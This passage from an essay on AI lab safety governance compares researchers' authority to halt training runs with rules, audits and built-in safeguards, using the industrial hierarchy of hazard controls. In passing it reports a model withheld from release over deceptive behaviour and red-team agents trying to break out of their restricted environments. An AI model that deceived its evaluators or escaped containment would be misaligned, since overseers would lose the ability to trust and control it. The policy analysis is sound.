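But these are mostly reasons to let researchers stop a model, and much weaker reasons to let them decide alone that it should proceed. A rule can let any senior researcher halt a run on suspicion, as OpenAI's proposed vetoes would, but require evidence and an outside check before the run starts again. A mistaken halt usually delays the company, while a mistaken approval may do other people harm that nobody can undo.

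Researchers who often stop training runs over false alarms would delay useful models, and their company might lose its lead to one that never stops. Managers might also begin to discourage objections, especially if each one costs millions of dollars. The right to stop a run is therefore more useful if researchers can use it in good faith without risking their careers.

Researchers can also share their special knowledge by writing it into a safety case or explaining it to an embedded evaluator. And knowing the system well doesn't guarantee a good decision. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June.

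### What industrial safety can and cannot settle

Thresholds, safety cases, evaluators and audits are rules or procedures. On the NIOSH hierarchy they are administrative controls, the same level as training, so the ranking of levels can't show that they work better than a researcher's trained judgement. The reasons behind the ranking are more useful, because they also apply within a level. A rule is stronger if fewer people have to make the right choice under pressure, if it stays in place when following it becomes expensive, and if the people it restrains can't remove it. By these standards, a legally required audit ranks above a company pledge, provided the auditor checks something that matters.

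The evidence for the ranking is strongest for known hazards. In the Campbell review, safety measures did better when they were based on firm evidence about what caused the injuries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI decided to shelve the model before it had found the root cause of the behaviour, which it still planned to investigate. Nobody can design a guard against an unidentified cause, so in the meantime someone has to make a judgement from the test results.

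The comparison with a factory is also weaker because AI researchers build many of their own safeguards. A worker at a saw usually gets a guard that someone else designed, sold and inspected, while in a laboratory the same group may train the model, configure its sandbox and write the monitor. The September incident began with a configuration error. When a laboratory replaces a researcher's decision with a built-in safeguard, the researcher's colleagues often end up making that decision earlier.

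The move is still worth making if others can test the result. During its pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. Such tests give engineers quick feedback that the people who approve releases rarely get. They can show that a particular safeguard fails while there is still time to repair it, though they can't show that no flaws remain.

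Built-in safeguards therefore work best for decisions that come up repeatedly and have a known way of going wrong. A researcher shouldn't decide each time whether a dangerous test may have an open internet connection, whether a run continues while a serious alert goes unanswered, or whether a model can skip a required evaluation because the launch is close. Software can enforce a fixed rule for each of these, and someone outside the team can check that it does.

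The ranking helps only indirectly in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A company can write down its criteria before it sees the results, which reduced assessors' bias in one study. It can also require someone outside the project to agree. But people still have to interpret ambiguous test results, and reviewers cannot supply evidence that the tests did not produce. When a model behaves in a way no one planned for, the researchers who notice should have the power to stop it, and someone else should decide when it may continue.

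The ranking helps least in deciding whether anyone should build much more capable AI. Its first option is elimination, and Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have proposed to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and the benefits could be great. A safety engineer would want both sides to consider elimination seriously before they discuss monitors and audits. But one company can't eliminate the hazard by stopping if its competitors continue, and the ranking doesn't measure what the public would give up if they all stopped. Governments and the people they answer to should make that decision, using evidence from researchers.
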